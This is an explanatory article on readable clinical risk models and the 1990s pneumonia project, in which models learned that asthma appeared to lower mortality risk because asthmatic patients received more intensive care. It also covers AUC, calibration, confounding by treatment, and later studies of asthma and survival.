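# Readable Clinical Risk Models and the Dangerous Rules They Revealed Before Deployment

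## What is a clinical risk model, and what makes one readable?

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that turns a patient's recorded findings into the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whether to admit or treat someone. Researchers usually derive the model from past patients' records, so it can contain patterns that were true of those records but would be dangerous as advice. In the best-known example, from a 1990s pneumonia project, a model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. A model is readable if a person can inspect its rules directly, which gives them a chance to notice such a pattern before the model influences anyone's care.

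*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 risk models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, yet very few are in routine use.

### Hospital or home

In the asthma case, doctors faced a routine decision about whether to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital or treat them at home. *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support* (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that pneumonia caught outside hospital leads to more than 100,000 admissions a year in the UK, and that roughly 10% of the patients admitted die there. Home treatment costs less and keeps patients away from hospital infections, and most patients prefer it. A predicted chance of death helps doctors judge whether home treatment is safe.

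Most major guidelines recommend using a severity score together with clinical judgement. CURB-65 counts five warning signs: confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. The Pneumonia Severity Index uses twenty items to sort patients into five classes. Among patients in the PORT cohort study, 30-day mortality ranged from 0.1% in the lowest class to 27% in the highest, according to *Impact of prior outpatient antibiotic use on mortality for community acquired pneumonia*. Hatton and colleagues note that both scores are less accurate for younger and older patients. They also object that the risk of death is only one part of the decision, because what matters is how much the patient would gain or lose from being in hospital. A patient can be at low risk because of hospital care, and sending that patient home would be a mistake.

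The pneumonia records from the 1990s cover 14,199 adults, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record has 46 inputs, including age, history of asthma, body temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues reanalyzed these records with a newer kind of model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The examples below use their numbers.

### Training data, test data and AUC

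Developers fit a model to training data, which are records with known outcomes, by adjusting it until its predictions closely match those outcomes. They then measure its accuracy on test data, which they did not use for fitting. Caruana and colleagues used the earlier study's split of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing.

The separation matters because a model can fit accidents of its training data. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data from 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from 14 inputs, ten of which were noise, and varied the number of patients used to fit each model. When they tested each model on its own training data, the models fitted to small samples had accuracies from 0.7 to just under 1, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The model fitted to all the patients reached 0.815.

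Collins and colleagues generally advise against splitting the data at random. A random split wastes records when there are few of them, and the test patients still come from the same source as the training patients, so a dangerous rule can improve a model's test results. If a hospital treats some group of patients unusually well, the group's good survival will show up in both the training and test data, and a model that has learned the pattern will do better on the test because of it.

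That experiment measures accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model gives a higher predicted risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. For example, suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 40% and 8%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 30%, 5% and 2%. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

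The AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the level at which surgeons recommend the more extensive operation. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, therefore needs its own check. The paper adds that no AUC value is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the measure does not account for how harmful each kind of error is.

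A high AUC also doesn't show where a model's accuracy comes from. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on a survey of 442,067 people in the United States to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. All ten reached an AUC of about 0.89. When the researchers removed two of the 39 inputs, an existing diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a record of a chest scan, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05. Both inputs tend to appear after doctors have found heart trouble, so they are of little help in screening people with undiagnosed disease.

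### Odds, log odds and the risk score

The readable models in this field add up contributions from a patient's findings. Adding probabilities can give a total above 100%, so the models use another scale.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 10% risk of death means odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is one death for every nine survivals. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log odds, also called the risk score. For a 10% risk it is about −2.2. An even chance has a score of 0, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn it back into a probability one uses

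p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Adding 1 to the score always multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the change in probability depends on the starting score. Going from −5 to −4 raises a patient's probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while going from 0 to +1 raises it from 50% to 73%. This makes the scores harder to read than they look. Marchesotti, Lécué and Magazzeni (2022) proposed replacing the conversion with one that expresses each contribution directly as an amount of probability. The clinical models discussed here still use log odds.

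### The additive formula

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is the outcome, 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability into log odds. On the right, b0 is a baseline, the same for every patient, x_j is the patient's value for input number j, and f_j is the shape function for that input, a curve that gives how much to add to or subtract from the score at each value. Each curve depends on a single input, so a person can plot it and read it.

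Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line, so each extra year of age has the same effect. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, which no straight line can match. The experts of the 1990s project had handled this by dividing age into ten ranges and giving the regression a separate yes-or-no input for each. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, the shape function has only two values, and the difference between them is the model's rule for that input.

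The formula allows different sets of curves to give the same predictions. As *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) explains, raising the curve for age by 1 everywhere and lowering the curve for temperature by 1 everywhere would change both plots but no prediction. A reader could then no longer take a value above zero to mean raised risk. Developers therefore centre each curve, shifting it so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjust the baseline to compensate.

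Centring also makes it possible to remove a term without changing the average score. Suppose 20% of patients have a finding worth one point. The centred term gives them +0.8 and everyone else −0.2, which averages to zero. An uncentred term would give them 1 and everyone else 0, so deleting it would lower the average score by 0.2 and make the patients as a group look healthier than they are. Deleting a centred term can still move the average probability a little, because the conversion from score to probability is curved. For example, if a term gives half the patients +0.3 and the other half −0.3 around a baseline score of −2.2, the average predicted risk is 10.3% with the term and 10.0% without it.

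Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk close to the death rate in the pneumonia data. The patient is 86 and has a fever above 41.5 °C, which adds a full point or more in the 2015 model, and every other term contributes nothing.

| | Added to score | Running score | Odds of death | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 0.16 | 14% |
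| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 0.43 | 30% |

The order of addition doesn't change the result, but it does change how much the fever raises the risk, which is about 13 percentage points if it is added first and about 16 if it is added after age. The fever adds one point to the log odds either way.

### Terms for pairs of inputs

A plain GAM cannot represent a finding whose effect depends on another finding. If cancer carries a different weight in a patient of 20 than in a patient of 80, two separate curves will miss it. The GA2M adds terms for selected pairs:

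g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

A reader can inspect each pair term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the term's contribution. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which form 1,035 possible pairs. They kept ten of these pairs, which gave the model 56 terms in all.

Pair terms bring back the ambiguity that centring was meant to remove. Suppose the score should rise by 1 only when a patient has both finding A and finding B. One model can express this with a pair term worth +1 when both are present. Another can give +1 for A, +1 for B and a pair term of −1 whenever the patient has at least one of them. The two models give every patient the same score, yet the first appears to show that neither finding matters alone, and the second that each is dangerous. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues,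 2019) showed that centring does not remove this ambiguity. Its method leaves in the pair term only what the single terms cannot express. It moves the average of each row and column of the pair's table into the single terms, and repeats this until every row and column averages zero. The averages depend on how common each kind of patient is, so the curves have a definite meaning only for a stated population.

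If part of a finding's effect sits in pair terms, the finding's own curve can look harmless even if the model has learned a dangerous rule about it, and deleting that curve would leave part of the rule in place.

### Glass-box and black-box models

Van Ness and colleagues call a model a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. GAMs, including logistic regression, meet this definition, and so do GA2Ms once the ambiguity in their pair terms is resolved. The most widely used version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as open-source software in *InterpretML*. Each shape function in an EBM works as a lookup table. The program looks up the contribution of each of the patient's values, adds the contributions and converts the total into a risk. A person with the printed plots could do the same by hand. A black-box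 model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, has no parts that can be read this way, so its users depend on separate methods that estimate afterwards which inputs mattered. Those estimates can be poor. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied one popular method, LIME, to an EBM, where the right answer is known, LIME ranked several wrong inputs among the ten strongest.

Making a model readable does not necessarily make it less accurate. In the same heart-attack survey, with the two doubtful inputs removed, the EBM had an AUC of 0.843, and the best of the ten models had 0.844. But plain logistic regression reached 0.841, so flexible models had little to gain on this task, and the results may not be as close on others.

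A complete description can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair plots EBMs produce in practice are so irregular that practitioners can neither interpret them nor check them against existing knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a single smooth hump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and approached the accuracy of GA2Ms. A clean plot shows exactly how much a finding adds to the model's predicted risk, but it still doesn't show why patients with that finding died more or less often.

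A doctor who reads the plots may find a dangerous rule, like the one about asthma, in a model that otherwise predicts deaths very well. The hospital must then decide what to do with the model. Discarding it would lose that accuracy for every other patient, but using it unchanged would put the misjudged patients at risk.

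## What happened in the 1990s pneumonia project?

Researchers in Pittsburgh had to make this decision in the mid-1990s. Their Cost-Effective HealthCare (CEHC) project set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It brought together machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University and clinical researchers from the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT). *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the tool the project wanted. Doctors could consult it when they were unsure about sending a patient home. Ideally, it would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper.

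### The patients and the eight methods

The 14,199 inpatients came from MedisGroups, a commercial database covering 78 hospitals in 23 US states. They were discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. The team included adults who came from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as the main diagnosis, and excluded patients with HIV and those who had been in hospital during the previous week (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). Clinical experts chose the 46 inputs from the more than 250 findings the database held for each patient, picking those they knew or suspected were related to death from pneumonia.

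The records differed somewhat from what a doctor would see when deciding whether to admit someone. For each finding, the database gave the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital. It also used the same code for normal findings and findings the medical record did not mention, so some patients coded as having no asthma may have had no note about it. The outcome was death in hospital within 60 days.

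The team used eight methods to build models from the training patients, then compared the models on the test patients:

- logistic regression
- a rule learner
- a neural network
- a simple Bayes classifier, which treats the findings as independent of each other once the outcome is known
- a nearest-neighbour method, which looked up the 400 most similar past patients and counted how many had died
- a "mixture of experts", which divides patients into overlapping groups and blends the groups' risks
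- two methods that search for networks of statistical dependence among the findings.

The resulting models differed greatly in size. One of the dependence methods led to a formula with nine variables and ten adjustable numbers. The neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers and took roughly 24 hours to train. Cooper and colleagues noted that it was difficult to see what a trained network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that was missing from the data.

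### How the rule learner worked

The rule learner produced rules that a doctor could read one at a time. One predicted survival if the patient was younger than 23 and had a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Another predicted death if systolic blood pressure was below 60.

The program started with general rules and made them more specific. It kept a rule that predicted reliably enough on the training patients and covered at least one patient no earlier rule covered. The team ran the program at four reliability thresholds and pooled the results into 738 candidate rules.

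A second program then chose among the candidate rules according to how serious their errors were. Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have survived anyway, so the team could give the first error a larger penalty. The program put the strongest rule at the top of a list. It then repeatedly re-rated the remaining rules, giving more weight to patients the list had misclassified so far, and added the best rule each time until all were ordered. Finally, it compared the empty list, the first rule alone, the first two rules and so on, and kept the list with the lowest total penalty on the training data.

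Ambrosino and colleagues repeated the selection with different costs. Some of their results on the 4,352 test patients were:

| Cost of calling a patient who died "low risk" (the opposite error costs 1) | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Share of all test patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 (9.8%) | 90% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 (3.0%) | 74% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 (1.0%) | 45% |
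| 80 | 287 | 1 (0.3%) | 17% |

With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the program classified almost everyone as low risk and was right 90% of the time, because about 90% of the patients survived. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. The model with a penalty of 30 for missed deaths met that standard, but it misclassified more than half of all patients, nearly always by labeling survivors high risk.

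The selected models were still fairly long, with between 90 and 427 rules in the 1997 comparison and an average of 204. When rules that applied to the same patient disagreed, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. If no rule applied, it classified the patient as high risk. A rule that predicted survival for patients with asthma would therefore add to the low-risk total. If no other rule applied to a patient with asthma, that rule alone would change the prediction from high risk to low risk.

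### Error rates within one percentage point

Cooper and colleagues compared the eight models by error rate rather than AUC. Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive, at levels from about 10% to about 60% of the test patients, and its error rate was the share of those selected who had died. At every level, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. At the 10% level, a typical model selected about 435 patients, of whom one or two died. One model could not select a group that small. At the 30% level, every model's error rate was below 1.5%.

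One percentage point is a large difference when the error rates are this low. The team also trained the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method repeatedly on new random splits of the data. At the 30% level, the average error rate was 0.9% for the neural network and 1.5% for the nearest-neighbour method, which would mean about 12 and 20 deaths among the roughly 1,300 patients selected.

The test set was too small to distinguish between most of the models. The researchers estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model would require at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some comparisons. The 1997 result therefore doesn't show which model was best, nor does it suggest that the neural network performed much better than logistic regression on these patients.

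Models with similar error rates also made different mistakes. At the 40% level, five of the models between them wrongly expected 53 patients to survive. Of these patients, 21 were misjudged by only one model and seven by all five. Choosing between two equally accurate models could therefore change which patients would be put in danger.

### The dataset behind the AUCs of 0.86 and 0.77

Caruana and colleagues later reported a bigger advantage for neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression on one pneumonia dataset. They put the gap at only about 0.02 for the 14,199 inpatients.

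They do not describe the first dataset, but the figures match the 0.863 and 0.774 in a paper they cite, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That paper's data came from the PORT cohort, 2,287 patients who enrolled between 1991 and 1994 in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. Some were treated at home. The researchers used 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing.

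The models in that study predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. In the test set, 79 patients had a dire outcome, and fewer than half of them died. The best neural network was of a newer kind that learned to predict dire outcomes together with related facts, such as length of stay and hospital costs, which can help a network form a better internal estimate of how ill a patient is. The final model averaged ten such networks, each with 15,104 adjustable weights.

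The researchers trained each kind of model on training sets of several sizes. Three of the eleven models had these AUCs:

| Training patients | Neural network | Logistic regression | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.851 |

Logistic regression got worse when it had the most data. Cooper and colleagues suggest this may have been because of how they selected its variables. Its earlier versions trailed the neural network by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the often-quoted 0.09 gap probably exaggerates what a hospital would lose by choosing logistic regression.

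The rule learner's final model had 35 rules and an AUC of 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the neural network's. On this dataset, at least, the project had a readable model that was nearly as accurate as its best black box.

### The asthma rule and the decision against the neural network

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner produced the asthma rule from one of the pneumonia datasets. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that the rule turned up one night and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real because asthmatic patients tended to get care sooner and to be treated more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home,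 these patients could lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

The neural network had learned from the same data, so the researchers assumed that it had picked up the same pattern. The 2015 paper presents this as certain. In slides for his talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) says only that the network "probably" had. Neither account describes a test of the network on asthmatic patients.

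The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the network, since the team knew of several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma variable. They were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. The rule learner had revealed the asthma pattern, but it might have missed others that the more accurate network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

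This argument would hold even if the network had not learned the asthma rule. The team had no practical way to list what the network had learned, so they could not know when they had finished correcting it. They decided to use only models people could read, such as logistic regression, even if those models were less accurate.

Logistic regression also learned that asthma lowers risk, according to the 2015 paper. But this flaw was a single negative weight on the asthma variable, which a person could find and change to zero or a positive value.

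### What the project's own papers record

Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, gave this account about twenty years after the events. The project's papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not mention an asthma rule. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues listed asthma as a variable, but their two example rules were about young age and low blood pressure. Cooper and colleagues printed the same two examples in 1997. The 2015 paper cites the 1995 one for the rule-learning method, so readers who follow the citation will learn how the program worked but will not find the asthma rule.

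The 2015 paper is the earliest printed account found so far of the rule, but there may be an earlier one. *Case-Based Explanation for Artificial Neural Nets* (Caruana, 2000) addressed how to explain neural networks, and appeared in a conference volume on their use in medicine and biology.

The papers suggest that the rule more likely came from the 14,199 inpatients than from the PORT cohort. The 35 rules that the program learned from the PORT cohort used 22 variables, and asthma was not among them, although an earlier run on the PORT data could also have produced the rule. The 2015 model later found lower risk for asthmatic patients in the same inpatient records. This is good evidence that the pattern was in the data, but it doesn't confirm what the team said or decided about it in the 1990s.

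The claim about logistic regression is harder to check. The regression in the 1997 comparison used 20 variables and nine interaction terms, and none of the interaction terms involved asthma. The paper does not print the model's coefficients, so readers cannot tell whether the regression gave asthma a negative weight. The final regression for the PORT cohort had 102 variables, and asthma was not among them, so the claim does not fit that model. For the inpatient data, the claim depends on the 2015 account.

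The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, gives a very different impression of the neural network. It calls the network the best model and estimates what hospitals would gain from using it. Cooper and colleagues chose a cutoff at which the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Five of those patients (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors actually treated 280 of the 686 at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network would have reduced the share of patients admitted from 59.2% to 42.6%. With about 1.26 million emergency visits a year and $7,096 saved per avoided admission, the estimated saving was $1.479 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

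The estimate depends heavily on patients who had received hospital care. Of the 394 patients the network would have sent home, doctors had admitted 132. The paper's figures imply that three of these 132 had a dire outcome even in hospital. The researchers assumed that all 132 would have fared the same at home, and said this needed further study. The asthma rule shows the danger of that assumption. The network's inputs included a history of asthma and any admission to intensive care for asthma in the past year, but the paper does not report how the network rated asthmatic patients.

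The network would also have admitted 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home. Three of them had a dire outcome, so doctors may have underestimated the risk to some of these patients.

Both accounts can be true, because a research team can decide that a model is too risky to use on patients and still publish its accuracy and potential savings. The 2005 paper also says that experimental studies would have to confirm the benefits before anyone could rely on them. But it says the network was not ready because hospitals did not yet have the necessary data in electronic form, which was expected to change within 10 to 15 years. It does not say that the team had rejected the network because nobody could read it. The 1997 remark about the difficulty of inspecting neural networks shows that the team knew of the problem at the time, but the decision to reject the network is known only from Caruana's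 later accounts.

### The Pneumonia Severity Index

The same patient records did lead to a tool that doctors came to use. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used logistic regression to derive the Pneumonia Severity Index from the records of the 14,199 inpatients. Michael Fine also worked on the CEHC project and co-authored its papers. Cooper and colleagues report that the index also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the PORT cohort.

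Caruana writes in his slides that the project "used logistic regression instead" of the neural network. This broadly fits the history of the index, but the team did not build the regression as a replacement after finding the asthma rule. Cooper and colleagues took the regression in their 1997 comparison from a study by Fine's group that had appeared by July 1995. The clinical researchers were already developing a readable score, and the project's papers do not connect that work with the asthma rule.

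The index does not appear to use asthma, so a history of asthma would not directly change a patient's score. Relias Media's *Pneumonia*, a summary for clinicians, lists the coexisting illnesses that Fine's group considered: cancer, heart failure, coronary artery disease, stroke, kidney disease and liver disease.

Leaving out asthma did not solve the wider problem with the data. Fine's group had suggested using an early version of the index to identify patients who needed less intensive care. In *Examining the Validity of Severity Measures in Today's Health Policy Context*, published in July 1995, Iezzoni called this premature, because a low death rate among patients who received hospital care did not show that they would do well without it. The asthma story illustrates the same problem, which Iezzoni described twenty years before the 2015 paper.

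Iezzoni also gave an example unrelated to better treatment. A patient with a severe chronic illness might ask for comfort care only, so doctors would not order the usual blood tests. The index would then rate the patient as low risk because the record showed no abnormal results. A doctor could read every item in the index and still miss this error, because it came from how the hospital recorded missing tests.

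A trial could answer part of Iezzoni's objection by showing what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. The neural network was never tested in one, but Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians could see the output of another model that predicted death. The patients used fewer hospital resources, and their well-being did not suffer. Such a result is reassuring about patients on average, but a small group, such as those with asthma, could still be harmed.

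## Why did the data say that asthma lowers risk?

If the project's doctors were right that faster and more aggressive care kept asthmatic patients alive, a model trained on the records could learn how often asthmatics died with that care, but not how often they would die without it. The first is the observed risk, which is how often patients of a given kind had the outcome under the care they received. A doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs to know the untreated risk, which is how often such patients would have had the outcome without the care that doctors might withhold on the model's advice.

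### How treatment can reverse a risk

The observed risk of a group is an average of two death rates, weighted by how many patients got the treatment:

observed risk = (share treated × death rate with treatment) + (share untreated × death rate without treatment)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose hospitals give intensive care to 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma and to 50% of the others, choosing at random within each group.

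| | Death rate without intensive care | Death rate with intensive care | Share who get it | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 15% | 8% | 50% | 11.5% |

The recorded death rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4% for asthmatics and 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 15% = 11.5% for the others. Without intensive care, asthmatics are more likely to die than other patients, but in the records they die less often. A GAM fitted to these records would give asthmatics a risk score about 0.49 lower than other patients, while a model of untreated risk would give them a score about 0.35 higher. These differences have opposite signs even though the records are correct and the GAM fits them perfectly.

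The reversal depends on how unequal the treatment is. If half the asthmatics got intensive care, the same share as other patients, 13% of them would die and the model would learn that asthma raises risk. With the other numbers unchanged, asthmatics look safer only when more than about 61% of them get intensive care.

Now suppose a hospital uses the model to send home every patient with a predicted risk below 10%. The asthmatics go home and the others stay. Even if treatment at home is as good as treatment on an ordinary ward, 20% of the asthmatics now die, so deaths per 1,000 asthmatics rise from 74 to 200. They also had the most to gain from staying, since intensive care lowers the death rate by 14 percentage points for asthmatics and by 7 for the others.

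A real model adds the asthma term to many others, so it would still give a high risk to an asthmatic who was very ill. The term matters most for patients close to the cutoff for admission. Suppose a hospital sends home patients with a predicted risk below 1%. A patient whose other findings give a risk of 1.5% would normally stay, but if that patient has asthma, the term lowers the score by 0.49 and the predicted risk to 0.9%, so the hospital sends the patient home.

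### Why testing rewards the rule

In the invented hospitals, 7.4% is the right prediction for the share of asthmatics who will die next year under the same care. Some uses of a risk model need this kind of prediction. Cooper and colleagues note that the company behind the pneumonia database collected it mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. An admission decision is different because it changes the care a patient receives.

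The project's test set could not expose the difference, because its asthmatics had received the same kind of care as those in the training set. With the invented numbers, such a test favours the dangerous rule. In a test set of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them asthmatic, a model that predicts a 7.4% risk of death for asthmatics and 11.5% for everyone else is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.519 with asthma as its only input. A model that ranks asthmatics as the riskier group, which is correct for untreated patients, has an AUC of 0.481, worse than guessing. If it also predicted the untreated risk of 20% for each asthmatic, it would forecast 200 deaths among them, but the test data would contain only 74. A developer who chose the model with the better test results would therefore choose the one that sends asthmatics home. Testing at other hospitals would not help if they also gave asthmatics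 more intensive care.

### The assumption about treatment at home

Cooper and colleagues knew they were using inpatient records to answer a question about home treatment. They wrote that this required assuming that a hospital patient with a very low probability of death "would also have a very low probability of death if treated at home". They accepted this assumption because the database held only inpatients.

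The assumption is reasonable for patients whom hospital care barely helps, such as a healthy young adult with mild pneumonia. It fails for patients whose risk is low because of hospital care, who included asthmatics, according to the doctors. The predicted risk does not distinguish between these groups. Two inpatients can both have a predicted risk of 1%, even if at home one would still have a 1% risk and the other a 5% risk.

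The inpatient records alone could not show how asthmatics fare at home, because the records included only patients admitted to hospital. Comparing asthmatics who received intensive care with those who did not could also mislead, because doctors choose the sicker patients for it. The invented example avoided this problem by assuming that hospitals chose patients at random within each group. In real records, the asthmatics left on an ordinary ward might be the mildest cases, so their low death rate would be weak evidence of what would happen to the sicker ones without intensive care.

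The most accurate data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home. Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would go home and do worse than they would have in hospital. They suggested instead randomizing which clinicians could consult the model. They also planned to use the PORT cohort to build models that predicted outcomes separately for each place of treatment, but the savings estimate in the project's 2005 paper still relied on the old assumption.

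### Did anyone check the intensive-care explanation?

Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care, where the care was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of the general population. They also say that asthmatics would have a much higher risk outside hospital. They give no data for any of these claims.

None of the 46 inputs records intensive care, so nobody could test the explanation with the data used to build the models. The original database held many more findings, but neither the 1997 paper nor the 2015 paper reports an analysis of who received intensive care. The explanation is a medical judgement that may well be correct, but there appears to be no published check of it in the original records.

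Little evidence is available from the same period. Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease*, studied residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who between 1964 and 1983 had serious infections with the bacterium that commonly causes pneumonia. They found no significant difference in intensive-care use between patients with and without asthma. But only 11 had asthma, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

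### Asthma and survival in later studies

A later study found a similar pattern in Swiss patients, though medical practice has changed since the 1980s. In *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) used records of every Swiss hospital stay from 2002 to 2010. They matched 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, by age, sex and month of admission. In hospital, 1.4% of the asthmatics died, compared with 4.8% of the others.

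The Swiss researchers could not adjust for how severe the pneumonia was, and their database did not record intensive care. They found that the asthmatics had more coexisting illness, averaging 1.7 on the Charlson index against 0.7 for the matched patients, and argued that this made the lower death rate more convincing. However, the Charlson index gives a point for chronic lung disease, so asthma itself could account for the whole difference.

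A much larger American study also found lower mortality among patients with asthma. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) compared 23,386 patients with asthma to 203,603 without it, all in hospital in 2012 with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. The study excluded current and former smokers to reduce confusion with lung disease caused by smoking. After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses, the odds of dying for patients with asthma were 0.41 times those for the other patients.

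Some studies found no such advantage. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 patients in Spain over 12 years and found similar mortality in people with and without asthma. Only 139 of them had asthma, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven covid-19 studies with 10,136 patients. The odds of death with asthma were 0.87 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10), so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

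The lower death rate among asthma patients in the pneumonia records was therefore probably not a quirk of one database. But the later studies give mixed evidence on whether intensive care caused it.

### More intensive care, or less?

Zein and Erzurum found that asthmatics were less likely than other patients to be admitted to intensive care, the opposite of what we would expect if intensive care explained their lower risk. Their odds of admission were 0.80 times those of other patients (confidence interval 0.64 to 0.99). Asthmatics were also more likely to survive urinary and skin infections, where a history of asthma gives doctors less reason to treat the infection aggressively.

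*Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* fits the doctors' explanation better. Patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than patients without it, needed invasive ventilation about equally often, and died less often. Doctors may have moved patients with asthma to intensive care earlier in their illness. However, these patients had viral infections, and the study could not show that intensive care caused the lower death rate.

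*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covered 2,469 people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Because all the patients received intensive care, access to it can't directly explain the difference. But if doctors send asthmatics there sooner, the asthmatics in the unit will be less ill on average, which will make asthma look protective. Six of the 17 patients who were having an asthma attack died (35.3%), so any advantage may not extend to asthma that is out of control.

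### Who gets into hospital, and when

Differences in admission could produce the rule even if every patient received the same care in hospital. In another invented example, 100 asthmatics and 100 other people have pneumonia, and five in each group die. Doctors admit the 80 sickest asthmatics, because asthma worries them, but only the 40 sickest of the others. All the deaths occur among admitted patients, so the hospital records show a death rate of 6.3% for asthmatics and 12.5% for the others. Asthma had no effect on survival, and the asthmatics' recorded death rate is lower because doctors admitted more of their milder cases.

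There is some evidence for this. *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* followed 7,284 people. Of the 587 who had asthma at the start, 26 (about 4.4%) later went into hospital with pneumonia, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. The higher rate could mean that asthmatics catch pneumonia more often, that doctors admit them more readily, or both. Terraneo and colleagues found that asthmatics had less severe pneumonia on arrival and were on average nine years younger than other patients. According to Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023), covid-19 patients with asthma in Connecticut also had lower organ failure scores, a median of 0.15 against 0.32 for patients without airway disease.

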